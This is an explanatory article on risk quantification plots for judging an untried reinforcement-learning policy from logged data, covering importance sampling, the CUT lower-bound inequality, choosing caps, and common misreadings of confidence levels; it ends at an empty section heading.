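# Risk quantification plots: judging a new reinforcement-learning policy by lower bounds at every confidence level

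## How can old data put a lower bound on the performance of an untried policy?

A risk quantification plot is a graph for deciding whether to put a new decision-making rule into service before anyone has run it. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take in which situations. The curve shows a lower bound on the new rule's average performance at each of many confidence levels, and a vertical line marks how well the current rule has done. One calculation produces all of these bounds from records of the current rule. Thomas (2015) named the plot in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

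The obvious alternative to using old data is to try the new rule on some users and measure the results. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, describe the drawbacks of doing this at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose software chooses which advertisements to show on a page of results. Engineers have to build the whole modification before they can test it, each test typically runs for a couple of months, and the tests must share a limited amount of traffic. Medical trials have a worse drawback, because a bad rule can harm the patients in them.

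### A website with two advertisements

For example, a website might show one of two advertisements, A or B, on each visit and count a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here, the actions are showing A and showing B, and the situation is what the site knows about the user at that moment. A *trajectory* is the record of one complete interaction. In this example, it covers all of one user's visits, with the situation, advertisement and reward at each. Its *return* is the total reward, which is the number of clicks. A policy's *expected return* is the average return per trajectory that it would earn if it were used indefinitely.

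The site has been running one policy, the *behavior policy*, which produced all the records. Its engineers have written another, the *evaluation policy*, and want to know its expected return. Estimating that from the behavior policy's records is *off-policy evaluation*. (Vocabulary varies. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, writes of a "target policy" and a "behavior or logging policy", and points out that the logging probabilities correspond to what students of medical treatment call propensities.)

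The example simplifies one from *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), which used a simulator that Adobe had trained on data from a large company's website. The simulator described each user by 31 numbers, and the policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per user.

Comparing advertisements by their clicks in the log can be misleading, because the behavior policy chose who saw each one. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this problem with a medical study of two kidney stone treatments, each given to 350 patients. Surgery succeeded in 78% of cases overall and a less invasive procedure in 83%, yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall rate because doctors used it mostly for small stones, which were easier to treat. Similarly,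 if the current policy shows advertisement B mainly to users who are about to buy something, B's click rate in the log will be higher than it would be if the policy showed B to all users.

### Reweighting the old trajectories

The repair is to weight each trajectory by how much likelier it would have been under the evaluation policy. Write b for the behavior policy, e for the evaluation policy, h for a trajectory and G(h) for its return. The probability of h under either policy is a long product. Some of its factors belong to the policy (the chance of showing this advertisement in this situation), and the rest belong to the world (who turns up, whether they click, when they come back). Swapping b for e changes only the policy's factors, so in the ratio of the two probabilities the world's factors cancel:

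w(h) = P(h under e) / P(h under b) = the product, over all visits, of e(advertisement, given situation) / b(advertisement, given situation)

This cancellation makes the method usable, because the engineers don't know how likely anyone is to click. They need only the probabilities that the two policies assign to the actions in the log, which they can compute because they have both policies. The ratio w(h) is called the *importance weight*, and w(h) × G(h) is the *importance-weighted return*. Statisticians had long used this technique, called importance sampling, and Doina Precup and others had brought it to reinforcement learning by 2000.

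Averaging the importance-weighted returns gives an estimate of the evaluation policy's expected return, and the estimate is *unbiased*: over repeated data sets it is right on average. The proof takes one line. Sum over all possible trajectories, each with the probability that the behavior policy gives it:

Σ P(h under b) × [P(h under e) / P(h under b)] × G(h) = Σ P(h under e) × G(h)

The right-hand side is the expected return of e by definition. The step requires the behavior policy to give nonzero probability to every action the evaluation policy might take, since otherwise some trajectories can never enter the log. If some of those actions have zero probability, the missing terms can only lower the average, because returns here are never negative, and Thomas and colleagues show that a lower bound computed from that average remains valid.

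Suppose, for example, that every user visits exactly twice and both policies ignore what they know about the user. The behavior policy shows A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, and the evaluation policy does the reverse. Each showing of A multiplies the weight by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, and each showing of B multiplies it by 3. Suppose also that, unknown to the engineers, users click on A 10% of the time and on B 20% of the time.

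| Advertisements shown | Probability under behavior policy | Probability under evaluation policy | Weight | Average clicks | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 1/9 | 0.2 | 0.0125 |
| A, B | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.05625 |
| B, A | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.05625 |
| B, B | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.225 |

The last column, which multiplies the behavior policy's probability by the weight and the average clicks, adds up to 0.35. This is exactly the expected number of clicks under the evaluation policy, which has two visits, each with a click probability of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.175. The expected number under the behavior policy is 0.25, so the old log contains evidence that the new policy is a good deal better.

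### A few trajectories with most of the weight

But the estimate depends heavily on very few users. A user who saw A twice and clicked once enters the average as 1/9, while a user who saw B twice and clicked once enters it as 9. Users who saw B twice make up about 6% of the log and supply 64% of the estimate. Most of them never click, so that 64% comes from roughly one user in 44. About one in ten logs of 100 users will include none of the users who saw B twice and clicked. The estimate then averages about 0.13, which makes the better policy look very bad.

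Longer trajectories make this much worse, because the factors multiply. With 20 visits instead of two, a user who saw B every time would have a weight of 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion. A typical user under the behavior policy sees B five times in 20 and has a weight of about 1/59,000. Nearly every trajectory in the log therefore adds almost nothing to the average, which depends on a few rare trajectories that the log may not contain.

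Thomas measured the effect in a gridworld, a toy problem in which a program moves around a four-by-four grid for at most 100 steps, collecting rewards and penalties. Returns were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The behavior policy moved at random, and the evaluation policy, a much better one, had a true expected return of about 0.900. The importance-weighted returns from 500,000 random trajectories averaged 0.900, correct to three decimal places. But about 70% of the individual values were close to zero, and the largest was 68.261, although no actual return can exceed 1. Thomas could rule out in advance only values above about 9 × 10⁵⁹.

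Half a million trajectories were enough in that comparison, but they would have been useless in a second one on the same grid. The new policy tended to stay on one rewarding square until time was nearly up, while the old policy seldom stayed there for long. One particular trajectory had a probability of about one half under the new policy and about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ under the old. Its weight is therefore above 10⁴⁶, and it alone accounts for about half of the expected value of the estimate. This trajectory never appeared in about four million samples, and the ordinary importance-sampling estimate stayed far below the true value of about 0.97. The estimate jumped whenever a fairly rare trajectory arrived, then fell as common ones diluted it. The estimator was still unbiased, because that term describes the average over all the data sets that could have been collected, and here a large part of that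 average comes from data sets that no one will ever see.

### The problem of 2015

So an engineer who has an estimate of 0.35 and needs to beat 0.25 has good reason to hesitate. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that a high predicted value is insufficient and that the engineer needs a lower bound that is correct with a confidence fixed in advance. Thomas and colleagues had set out that task the year before, writing that off-policy methods "heretofore have not provided confidences regarding the accuracy of their estimates". They called it *high-confidence off-policy evaluation*. A method for this task takes old trajectories, a new policy and a confidence level, and returns a lower bound on the new policy's expected return that should hold with that confidence.

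"Heretofore" was too strong, since the dissertation, some months later, names two predecessors. Bottou and colleagues had already put confidence intervals around importance-sampling estimates at Bing, after clipping the largest weights. In 2007, Shie Mannor and co-workers had estimated from data how the environment behaves, then bounded the bias and variance of predictions from that model. Thomas objects that the Bing method gives only approximate intervals, discards data, handles only one behavior policy, and sets its clipping threshold by a simple heuristic. Mannor's formulas require the true properties of the environment, which are unknown, and become approximate when estimates are used instead. On this account, the 2015 contribution was a practical bound with a real guarantee. This claim is narrower than the original but seems fair.

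*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls high-confidence evaluation "relatively underdeveloped". *Hi-CoLA* (2026), which trains a controller for flexible-route public transport, computes its lower bounds with the 2015 method.

The guarantee itself is short. Let D be the data, ρ(e) the true expected return of the evaluation policy, and δ the *error rate*, the largest chance of a mistake that the user will accept. A lower bound at confidence level 1 − δ is a function L of the data such that

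Pr( ρ(e) ≥ L(D, δ) ) ≥ 1 − δ

For a 95% bound, δ is 0.05. The only source of randomness in this expression is the data D. The two policies, δ and ρ(e) are all fixed, although ρ(e) is unknown. The bound L is random because it is computed from D. Another month's visitors would have produced a different log and therefore a different bound.

If returns lie between 0 and 1, a function that always outputs 0 satisfies the definition at every confidence level, but it is useless. A good method gives bounds that are as high as the definition permits. The long upper tail of the importance-weighted returns makes this hard, because standard bounds on a mean loosen as the largest possible value grows. Thomas's CUT inequality addresses this by capping the large importance-weighted returns before bounding their mean. The bound remains valid after capping, though it may be lower.

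### What the 95% is about

In a story Thomas tells, an executive asks a researcher for a 95% lower bound on the performance of a new policy, and the researcher's method returns 0.8. The researcher should report that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound. It would be wrong to say that the policy will score at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, a misreading Thomas often met when presenting the work. Once the data are in, 0.8 and the policy's expected return are both fixed numbers, so no randomness remains for a probability to describe. The 95% is a property of the method. If a thousand parallel websites had each collected a log and run the same calculation, no more than about fifty would have got a bound above the policy's expected return. The executive can't tell from the definition whether this website is one of the fifty.

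A 95% confidence level describes how often a procedure gives correct bounds, which can differ from how sure a reader should be of a particular bound. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a valid 50% interval that is either the entire number line or a single point. For a similar example with lower bounds, suppose a procedure ignores the data and rolls a twenty-sided die, reporting a lower bound of 1 on a 20 and 0 on anything else. If the policy's expected return is at least 0 but below 1, the bound is correct exactly 95% of the time, so the procedure meets the definition of a 95% lower bound. But a reader who knows that the return lies in this range can tell that a bound of 1 is false and a bound of 0 is true, and so should not be 95% sure of either.

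According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, assigning a probability to the claim about this particular policy also requires a prior distribution, which describes how good such policies were thought to be before the data were seen. This probability can be very different from the confidence level. Suppose a research group proposes 1,000 policies, of which only 10 truly have an expected return of 0.8 or more. A 95% method may return a bound of 0.8 or higher for as many as 5% of the other 990, about 50 policies, and still satisfy the definition. If it also does so for 6 of the 10 good policies, then about 56 policies have such a bound, but only 6 of them truly have an expected return of 0.8 or more. The probability that the executive wanted is then about 11%, even though the bound is valid at 95%.

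Most people get this wrong, including trained people. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) found about a dozen studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read confidence intervals, with over 5,700 participants in total. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval, and about 2% rejected all six. Experience made no noticeable difference. The exact rates should be treated with some caution because scholars still dispute which wordings count as errors, but the probability reading was found across disciplines and career stages. Thomas and colleagues came close to it in their conference paper when they wrote that their bounds limit "the probability of different levels of degradation" after deployment.

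Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, denied that they give the probability that a particular bound is true. He offered them as a rule of conduct. If you act as though each bound were true, the method's error rate limits how often you will be wrong over a long run of decisions. This is useful to a company that evaluates new policies every month, but less useful to an executive who has only one policy to judge.

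## What is a risk quantification plot, and what does it add to a single lower bound?

An executive who has only a 95% lower bound of 0.50 can't tell how low the policy's expected return might be if this log is the one in twenty for which the bound fails. The expected return would then be below 0.50, but it could be 0.49 or 0.05. Thomas therefore computed the bound for a dense set of error rates between 0 and 1 and displayed the results in a *risk quantification plot*.

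### Axes, curve and markings

The horizontal axis is expected return and the vertical axis is confidence. For each error rate δ, the bounding method returns a lower bound L(δ), and the curve passes through the point (L(δ), 1 − δ). A vertical line marks the current policy's observed performance. Other vertical lines may mark point estimates of the new policy's expected return, which have no confidence attached. Thomas's example came from a simulator, so it could also include a line for the new policy's "true" return, which nobody knows in practice before deployment.

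A reader can use the curve in two directions. Going across from a height of 0.95 to the curve, and then down, gives the 95% lower bound. Going up from a particular return to the curve gives the highest confidence level whose lower bound is at least that return. If that return is the *baseline*, which the new policy has to beat, this height is the *confidence at the baseline*. In their conference paper, Thomas and colleagues had already required the method to work in both directions, taking either a confidence level or a proposed bound and computing the other.

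The curve falls from left to right because a bound at a higher confidence level has to be correct for a larger share of the logs that might have been collected, and a method achieves this by reporting a lower number. This is easiest to see in the bound based on Student's t distribution:

L(δ) = m − (s/√n) × t(1 − δ)

Here m is the average of the n importance-weighted returns, s is their standard deviation, and s/√n is the standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from log to log. The multiplier t(1 − δ) is the value that a t-distributed variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − δ. For a log of thousands of users, it nearly equals the normal distribution's value, which is about 1.645 at 95% and 3.090 at 99.9%. Raising the confidence level increases the multiplier, which lowers the bound.

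At 50% confidence the multiplier is zero, so the curve passes through the estimate. Below 50% the "lower bound" is above the estimate, which is valid for a number that has to be correct only 20% or 30% of the time, but of little use. Curves from the CUT inequality instead reach zero confidence at a value below the average capped return.

### From an unnamed figure to a name

The plot first appeared, without a name, as the last figure in the 2015 conference paper. Thomas and colleagues said it gave "our confidence for every possible lower bound" and argued that it characterized the risk of deployment. They drew three curves for the same policy, each from a larger log than the last, and marked the expected returns of the old and new policies on the horizontal axis.

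Later that year, *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, by Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, introduced the name "risk plots". These plots were the final output of a system for choosing which offers to show on a bank's website. The axes were labelled "Performance" and "Confidence", and the graphs often showed several curves to compare policies or ways of computing the bound. Thomas's dissertation, dated September 2015, introduced the name "risk quantification plot" and made the current policy's performance part of the definition.

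Adobe used similar language in its patent applications, including *Searching for Safe Policies to Deploy* (2016), which names Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh as inventors. The main claim of a companion application, *Risk Quantification for Policy Deployment*, covers software that deploys a new policy once there is enough confidence that its performance reaches a threshold based on the current policy. Such a rule needs one confidence level and one threshold. Software can apply it without a plot, so the plot is mainly for people who have to make or defend the decision themselves.

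The dissertation's name for these graphs didn't replace the earlier one. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), which Thomas co-authored, still calls them "risk plots".

Statisticians had been drawing very similar curves for much longer. Singh, Xie and Strawderman (2007), in *Confidence distribution (CD)*, describe a function that collects the *upper* confidence bounds on an unknown quantity at every level, an idea they trace to Ronald Fisher's work on fiducial distributions. That curve rises from left to right. If H(x) is its height at x, the t-based risk quantification plot has height 1 − H(x), so it is the same curve upside down. Other names for H include "p-value function" and "significance function", according to *Likelihood-Based Confidence Curves for Bounded Parameters* (2026).

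The older theory also gives a condition for a whole curve to be valid, based on the curve's height at the policy's true expected return, a point that nobody can locate on a real plot. For a confidence distribution in the strict sense, this height is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 over repeated logs. An exact bound such as CUT need only satisfy a one-sided version, in which the height exceeds 1 − δ in at most a fraction δ of logs. *Leveraging the Fisher randomization test using confidence distributions* (2020) states the corresponding condition for curves of this conservative kind. Thomas and colleagues' contribution in 2015 was to draw a curve of this already known shape for a policy that had never been run and to put the current policy beside it.

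### Two policies with the same 95% bound

Thomas argues for drawing the whole curve because a 95% lower bound can exceed the true expected return, and when it does, it gives no information about how bad the performance might be. In Thomas's view, fully quantifying the risk requires a bound for every possible δ, or at least for a dense sample of them.

Suppose a company is considering two new policies. Policy A has an estimated return of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.0608. Policy B has an estimated return of 0.52 with a standard error of 0.01216, perhaps because it is closer to the current policy and its importance weights vary less. Normal approximations give the following bounds.

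| Confidence level | Lower bound for A | Lower bound for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| 80% | 0.549 | 0.510 |
| 90% | 0.522 | 0.504 |
| 95% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 99% | 0.459 | 0.492 |
| 99.9% | 0.412 | 0.482 |

The two curves cross at 95% confidence, where both bounds are 0.50, so a company that computed only 95% bounds could miss the difference in safety between the policies. B's curve is nearly vertical, so raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% lowers its bound by less than 0.02. The same change lowers A's bound by almost 0.09. At 80% confidence, however, A's bound is well above B's.

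If the current policy has an expected return of 0.48, the confidence at that baseline would be about 97.6% for A and 99.95% for B. The corresponding error rates, 2.4% and 0.05%, differ by a factor of nearly 50, although the 95% bounds are identical.

The extra levels also partly answer the executive's worry about the unlucky log. If the normal approximation is right, the 95% bound fails for 5% of logs and the 99.9% bound for 0.1%. The 99.9% bound is lower, so whenever it fails, the 95% bound fails too. Among the logs on which the 95% bound fails, the 99.9% bound therefore also fails for only one in fifty. For B, this means that if the 95% bound failed, the expected return would usually be only slightly below it.

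### How much of this is new information?

The example supports Thomas's argument against reporting a bare bound. It is weaker support for drawing a whole curve, because the company could have told A and B apart by looking at their estimates. For a t-based bound, the estimate m and a single bound L₀ at error rate δ₀ are enough to recover the standard error if the sample size is known:

s/√n = (m − L₀) / t(1 − δ₀)

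Substituting this into the formula for the bound gives the rest of the curve:

L(δ) = m − (m − L₀) × t(1 − δ) / t(1 − δ₀)

For A, the 99.9% bound is 0.60 − 0.10 × 3.090/1.645, or 0.412, as in the table. The only level that won't do for L₀ is 50%, where the bound equals the estimate and so carries no information about the standard error. A reader who is told "estimate 0.60, 95% lower bound 0.50" thus has everything in A's column. What the reader of the bare bound lacked was one number. (The estimate does have to be the average from which the bound was computed. On Thomas's own plot, the marked estimate came from a different estimator.)

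Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, did this kind of reconstruction for a study of antidepressant prescriptions during pregnancy and later autism diagnoses in the children. The study's final analysis estimated that the rate of diagnosis after exposure was 1.61 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.997 to 2.59. Rafi and Greenland used these published figures, without the patients' records, to draw a curve covering every confidence level.

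With other bounds, two numbers may not be enough to work out the bounds at other confidence levels. For example, Thomas and colleagues choose the cap in the CUT inequality with a formula that contains δ, so the cap can change with the confidence level. A different cap changes the average of the capped returns and their spread. The estimate and the 95% bound don't show how much of the total comes from the few returns that a cap would reduce.

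Curves can also be lopsided in ways that the t-based formula cannot reproduce. Hjort and Schweder (2017), in *Confidence Distributions and Related Themes*, give an example from sprinting. They used 195 races of 10.00 seconds or better from 2000 to 2007 to estimate the probability that someone would run 100 metres in 9.72 seconds or less in 2008, as Usain Bolt then did. The estimate was 0.034 and the 90% interval ran from 0 to 0.189, more than four times as far above the estimate as below it. An estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error would have missed this asymmetry. Importance-weighted returns are lopsided too, so a method that accounts for their shape can produce a curve worth seeing in full.

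Even then, every point on the curve comes from the same log. The plot may summarize that log more fully than two numbers would, but plotting more levels doesn't raise any of the bounds. A company that finds the 99.9% bound too low needs more data, a tighter bounding method or a different policy.

### What the picture is good for

A plot can be useful without containing new information, as the antidepressant study shows. The study reported no association because its 95% interval included 1, by a margin of 0.003. On Rafi and Greenland's curve, every ratio between 1 and 2.58 is more compatible with the data than 1 is. The published interval already implied this, but the study used it only to check whether 1 was inside. A company can make the same mistake by asking only whether a new policy's 95% bound exceeds the current policy's return. A policy that falls just short and one that falls far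 short both fail this check, but they look quite different on a plot.

The plot also means the analyst doesn't have to choose one error rate for everyone. A retailer changing a banner might tolerate an error rate of 20%, while a hospital changing a dosing rule might want 0.1%. Both can read their bound from the same curve, although Thomas warns that the bounds on a plot need not all hold at once. Readers can also see that two curves cross, as those of A and B do, more easily from a graph than from two pairs of numbers.

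The usual design suits Thomas's purpose rather poorly. His argument concerns what may happen when a 95% bound fails, so the levels that matter are those above 95%. On an ordinary vertical axis ten centimetres tall, the range from 95% to 99.9% takes up about five millimetres. One of the 2015 risk plots has confidence labels only from 0.5 to 0.9. Rafi and Greenland also graph their results on a logarithmic scale, which measures surprise as the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would be as surprising as the data. A 5% error rate corresponds to about 4.3 heads and a 0.1% error rate to about 10. On this scale, the range from 95% to 99.9% would be longer than the range from 50% to 95%.

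Stretching the axis would make the least trustworthy part of a t-based curve more prominent. Rafi and Greenland caution that normal approximations get worse as the error rate shrinks. A's 99.9% bound of 0.412 depends more on the normal assumption than its 95% bound does, though both appear in the table to three decimal places.

It is an open question whether people make better decisions with such a plot. Hjort and Schweder quote a data science manager at Facebook who regretted not seeing a confidence curve earlier, but that is an anecdote. Rafi and Greenland, who recommend these graphs, concede that they are still little used after decades of promotion. They also find little evidence that such reforms, including their own, improve reporting unless editors and reviewers insist on correct interpretation.

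The plot could also make matters worse, because a curve that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 looks like a graph of the probability that the policy's expected return exceeds each value on the horizontal axis. An executive who reads A's curve that way will conclude that there is an 80% chance of a return above 0.549. Singh and colleagues stress that a confidence distribution expresses what an analyst has inferred from the data and is not a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, and the same is true of this curve. People also misread a single 95% bound this way, but the plot encourages the mistake at every confidence level.

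## How is the curve computed?

The curves in the 2015 conference paper and the plot in the dissertation all use the CUT inequality, which turns a list of importance-weighted returns into a lower bound. An analyst with a log of trajectories and both policies' action probabilities can draw one as follows.

1. Rescale the returns so that none is negative, and compute the importance-weighted return of every trajectory.
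2. Set aside a small part of these values. Thomas and colleagues set aside one in twenty.
3. Use the values set aside to choose a cap, c.
4. Among the remaining n values, replace every value above c with c. Compute the average m and the sample variance V of the results.
5. For each error rate δ on a fine grid, such as 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999, compute the lower bound

L(δ) = m − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n)

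6. Plot the points (L(δ), 1 − δ), join them and add the vertical lines for the current policy and any point estimate.

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula subtracts two margins from the capped average. The margin containing c, the *range term*, allows for the largest value that a capped return can take. The margin containing V, the *variance term*, allows for how much the average varies from log to log. If the same cap is used for every δ, the curve depends on only four numbers (m, V, n and c), and m and V can be computed in a single pass through the data.

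### Where the formula comes from

The CUT inequality applies to n independent random values X₁, …, Xₙ that are never negative and whose expected values are all at most μ. In this application, Xᵢ is the importance-weighted return of trajectory i, and μ is the new policy's expected return. Each value has a cap cᵢ > 0, fixed in advance, and Yᵢ is the smaller of Xᵢ and cᵢ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

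μ ≥ [1 / Σ(1/cᵢ)] × [ Σ(Yᵢ/cᵢ) − 7n ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( ln(2/δ)/(n − 1) × Σᵢⱼ(Yᵢ/cᵢ − Yⱼ/cⱼ)² ) ]

The caps may differ because a log can come from several behavior policies, some of which produce much larger importance weights than others. The theorem also requires only that the expected values be at most μ, so the bound remains valid when the old policy never takes some action that the new one might take.

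The proof starts from the fact that capping can only lower a value, so the expected value of each Yᵢ is at most μ too. Any lower bound on the expected capped returns is therefore also a lower bound on μ, and capped returns are easier to work with because they have a known range. Dividing each Yᵢ by its cap gives a number Zᵢ between 0 and 1. Write Z̄ for the average of these numbers. Since no Yᵢ has an expected value above μ,

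E[Z̄] ≤ (μ/n) × Σ(1/cᵢ)

The proof now needs a lower bound on E[Z̄], which comes from an inequality that Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved for independent values between 0 and 1. Applied to the numbers 1 − Zᵢ, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E[Z̄] ≥ Z̄ − √(2V_Z ln(2/δ) / n) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where V_Z is the sample variance of the Zᵢ. Combining the two inequalities for E[Z̄] and solving for μ gives the theorem. With one common cap, Σ(1/cᵢ) is n/c, and multiplying through by c turns Z̄ into m and V_Z into V/c². The result is the formula in step 5. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, a second paper from the same year, use the inequality in this simpler form.

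The constants 2 and 7/3 arise because the true variance is unknown. Maurer and Pontil begin with Bennett's inequality, an older result that uses the true variance and has a range term of only ln(1/δ)/(3n). They also prove that the true standard deviation is unlikely to exceed the sample's by more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)). Either statement can fail, so each gets half of the permitted error rate, which turns 1/δ into 2/δ. Replacing the true standard deviation in Bennett's inequality with its upper limit adds about 2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1) to the margin. Adding this 2 to the 1/3 in Bennett's range term gives 7/3, so six sevenths of the final range term comes from estimating the variance from the log.

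### A curve from 10,000 trajectories

Suppose 10,000 trajectories remain after step 2, the cap is 5, the capped average is 0.50 and the sample variance is 1. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.689. The range term is 7 × 5 × 3.689 / (3 × 9,999), or 0.0043, and the variance term is √(2 × 3.689 / 10,000), or 0.0272. Subtracting both terms from 0.50 gives a bound of about 0.469. The table repeats the calculation for other confidence levels. Its last column gives the t-based bound for the same capped returns, whose standard error is 0.01.

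| Confidence level | Range term | Variance term | CUT bound | t-based bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.0089 | 0.0390 | 0.452 | 0.469 |
| 99% | 0.0062 | 0.0326 | 0.461 | 0.477 |
| 95% | 0.0043 | 0.0272 | 0.469 | 0.484 |
| 80% | 0.0027 | 0.0215 | 0.476 | 0.492 |
| 50% | 0.0016 | 0.0167 | 0.482 | 0.500 |
| 0% | 0.0008 | 0.0118 | 0.487 | no limit |

The t-based curve passes through the average, but the CUT curve drops to zero confidence below it. At δ = 1, where a bound may be wrong every time, ln(2/δ) is ln 2, or 0.693, so both margins are still positive and the bound is 0.487. The CUT curve is therefore at zero confidence for returns of 0.487 and higher.

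If the current policy earned 0.49, the CUT curve has a height of zero at that baseline, even though the new policy's capped returns average 0.50. The t-based curve has a height of about 84% there. Zero confidence here means that the CUT method cannot produce a bound as high as 0.49 from this log. It is not evidence that the new policy would earn less than 0.49. The gap between 0.487 and 0.50 comes from the 2 inside the logarithm, which results from how the proof divides the error rate.

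### From a proposed return to a confidence level

The formula in step 5 is a quadratic equation in √ln(2/δ), so an analyst can also solve it for the confidence level that goes with a given return. For a proposed return r, let

a = 7c / (3(n − 1)),  b = √(2V/n),  x = [−b + √(b² + 4a(m − r))] / (2a)

The confidence that μ is at least r is 1 − 2exp(−x²) if x is a positive real number and that expression is positive. Otherwise, the confidence is zero. Thomas and colleagues' version of this solution also allows a separate cap for each trajectory.

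In the example, a is 0.001167 and b is 0.01414. For a baseline of 0.47, x is about 1.84 and the confidence is about 93.3%. This is consistent with the table's bounds of 0.476 at 80% confidence and 0.469 at 95%. With a fixed cap, an analyst could draw the whole curve by computing its height this way at each return on the horizontal axis, and would get the same curve as in step 5.

### Choosing the cap

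A high cap makes the range term large and lets a few very large values increase the variance. A low cap removes so much from the large returns that the capped average falls well below the quantity the analyst wants to bound. The website with two advertisements, where the old policy gets 0.25 clicks per user and the new one would get 0.35, shows both effects. The largest possible importance-weighted return there is 18, from a user who saw B twice (a weight of 9) and clicked both times. The table gives the bounds for a log whose capped average and variance equal their expected values.

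| Cap | Capped average | 95% bound, 1,000 users | 95% bound, 10,000 users | 99.9% bound, 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.115 | 0.156 | 0.149 |
| 5 | 0.238 | 0.126 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| 9 | 0.328 | 0.133 | 0.283 | 0.259 |
| 18 (no effect) | 0.350 | 0.061 | 0.292 | 0.257 |

With 1,000 users, a cap of 9 more than doubles the 95% bound, but the bound stays below the old policy's 0.25. With 10,000 users, the range term is a tenth as large, and the 95% bound is highest with no cap. At 99.9% confidence the margins are wider, and a cap of 9 gives a slightly higher bound than no cap.

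The choice of cap matters far more when each trajectory has twenty decisions. Thomas and colleagues tried different caps on a simplified version of the mountain-car problem, in which a simulated car too weak to climb a hill directly must first reverse up the slope behind it. They had 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps, with importance-weighted returns averaging 0.191. The largest return in the data was about 316, but the largest they could not rule out was over a billion. Using that possible maximum as the cap gave a 95% lower bound of −129,703 on a quantity that cannot be negative. The best cap was around 100, and the method's own choice of cap gave a bound of 0.154.

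*New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (Liang, Jiang and Fu, 2025) derives a formula for the best cap in a closely related problem. When the squared importance weights have a finite average, the best cap is proportional to √(n / ln(2/δ)). A hundred times as much data would raise it tenfold, and going from 50% to 99.9% confidence would cut it by more than half. The formula doesn't apply exactly here, because the paper caps the weights rather than the weighted returns and bounds errors in both directions. But in the table above, the best cap also rises with the number of users and falls with the confidence level.

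An analyst can't try every cap on the full log and keep the one with the highest bound, because Thomas's proof would fail in two places that he points out. The capped values would no longer be independent, since each would depend on the cap and the cap would depend on all the data. The cap could also be correlated with the returns it limits, which would invalidate the step from the expected capped returns to μ. In effect, the analyst would be picking the cap that happened to make this log look best. The Bing engineers' threshold had this flaw, since they set it at the fifth-largest weight in the same data, and this is one reason their intervals are only approximate.

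The analyst splits the data into a small set for choosing the cap and a large set for computing the bound, so the values used to compute the bound have no part in the choice. For each candidate cap, the analyst computes the average and variance of the capped values in the small set, then puts them into the formula with the n of the large set. This predicts the bound that the large set would give. The analyst then applies the cap with the highest prediction to the large set. Thomas and colleagues also require the cap to be at least 1, because they rescale returns so that the expected return lies between 0 and 1.

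How many values to set aside is a matter of judgment. The conference paper sets aside one in twenty, which widens the variance term by about 2.6%, because that term shrinks with the square root of n. In the dissertation's main version of the procedure, Thomas sets aside one in five, which widens the term by about 12%. Another version in the dissertation also sets aside one in twenty, but with fewer than 200 trajectories it uses a single randomly chosen importance-weighted return as the cap. Thomas calls the scheme ad hoc and suggests that it would be better to use the data to decide how many values to set aside.

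### A new cap for each confidence level

The published method can choose a different cap at each point on the curve, and every bound is still valid at its own confidence level. The method chooses the cap for each δ using only the small set, so the cap doesn't depend on the large set, and the theorem holds for any fixed cap.

The curve may be uneven, though, because the choice of cap can depend on very few trajectories. In the advertising example, only users who saw B twice and clicked both times have a return above 9, and they make up one user in 400. If the analyst sets aside 526 users to choose the cap, leaving 10,000, the smaller set will contain 1.3 such users on average. More than a quarter of such sets will contain none, and caps above 9 will then look useless at every confidence level.

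For example, suppose the analyst considers only caps of 9 and 18. With perfect information, the analyst would switch from 18 to 9 at about 99.8% confidence. If the small set leads the analyst to switch at 97%, the bound drops suddenly from 0.287 to 0.279. If it delays the switch until 99.99%, the bound jumps up from 0.239 to 0.246, so the curve shows a higher bound at a higher confidence level. This looks like a programming error, but the guarantees still hold.

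A safe way to remove such a reversal is to replace each bound with the lowest one found at that or any lower confidence level. This can only lower bounds, so they all stay valid. The theorem doesn't justify raising the smaller bound to match the larger one when the two use different caps. A simpler remedy is to use a single cap for the entire curve, suited to the confidence level that matters most for the decision. In the advertising example, using a cap of 18 throughout would lower the 99.9% bound by only 0.001.

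### Different estimators for the curve and the point estimate

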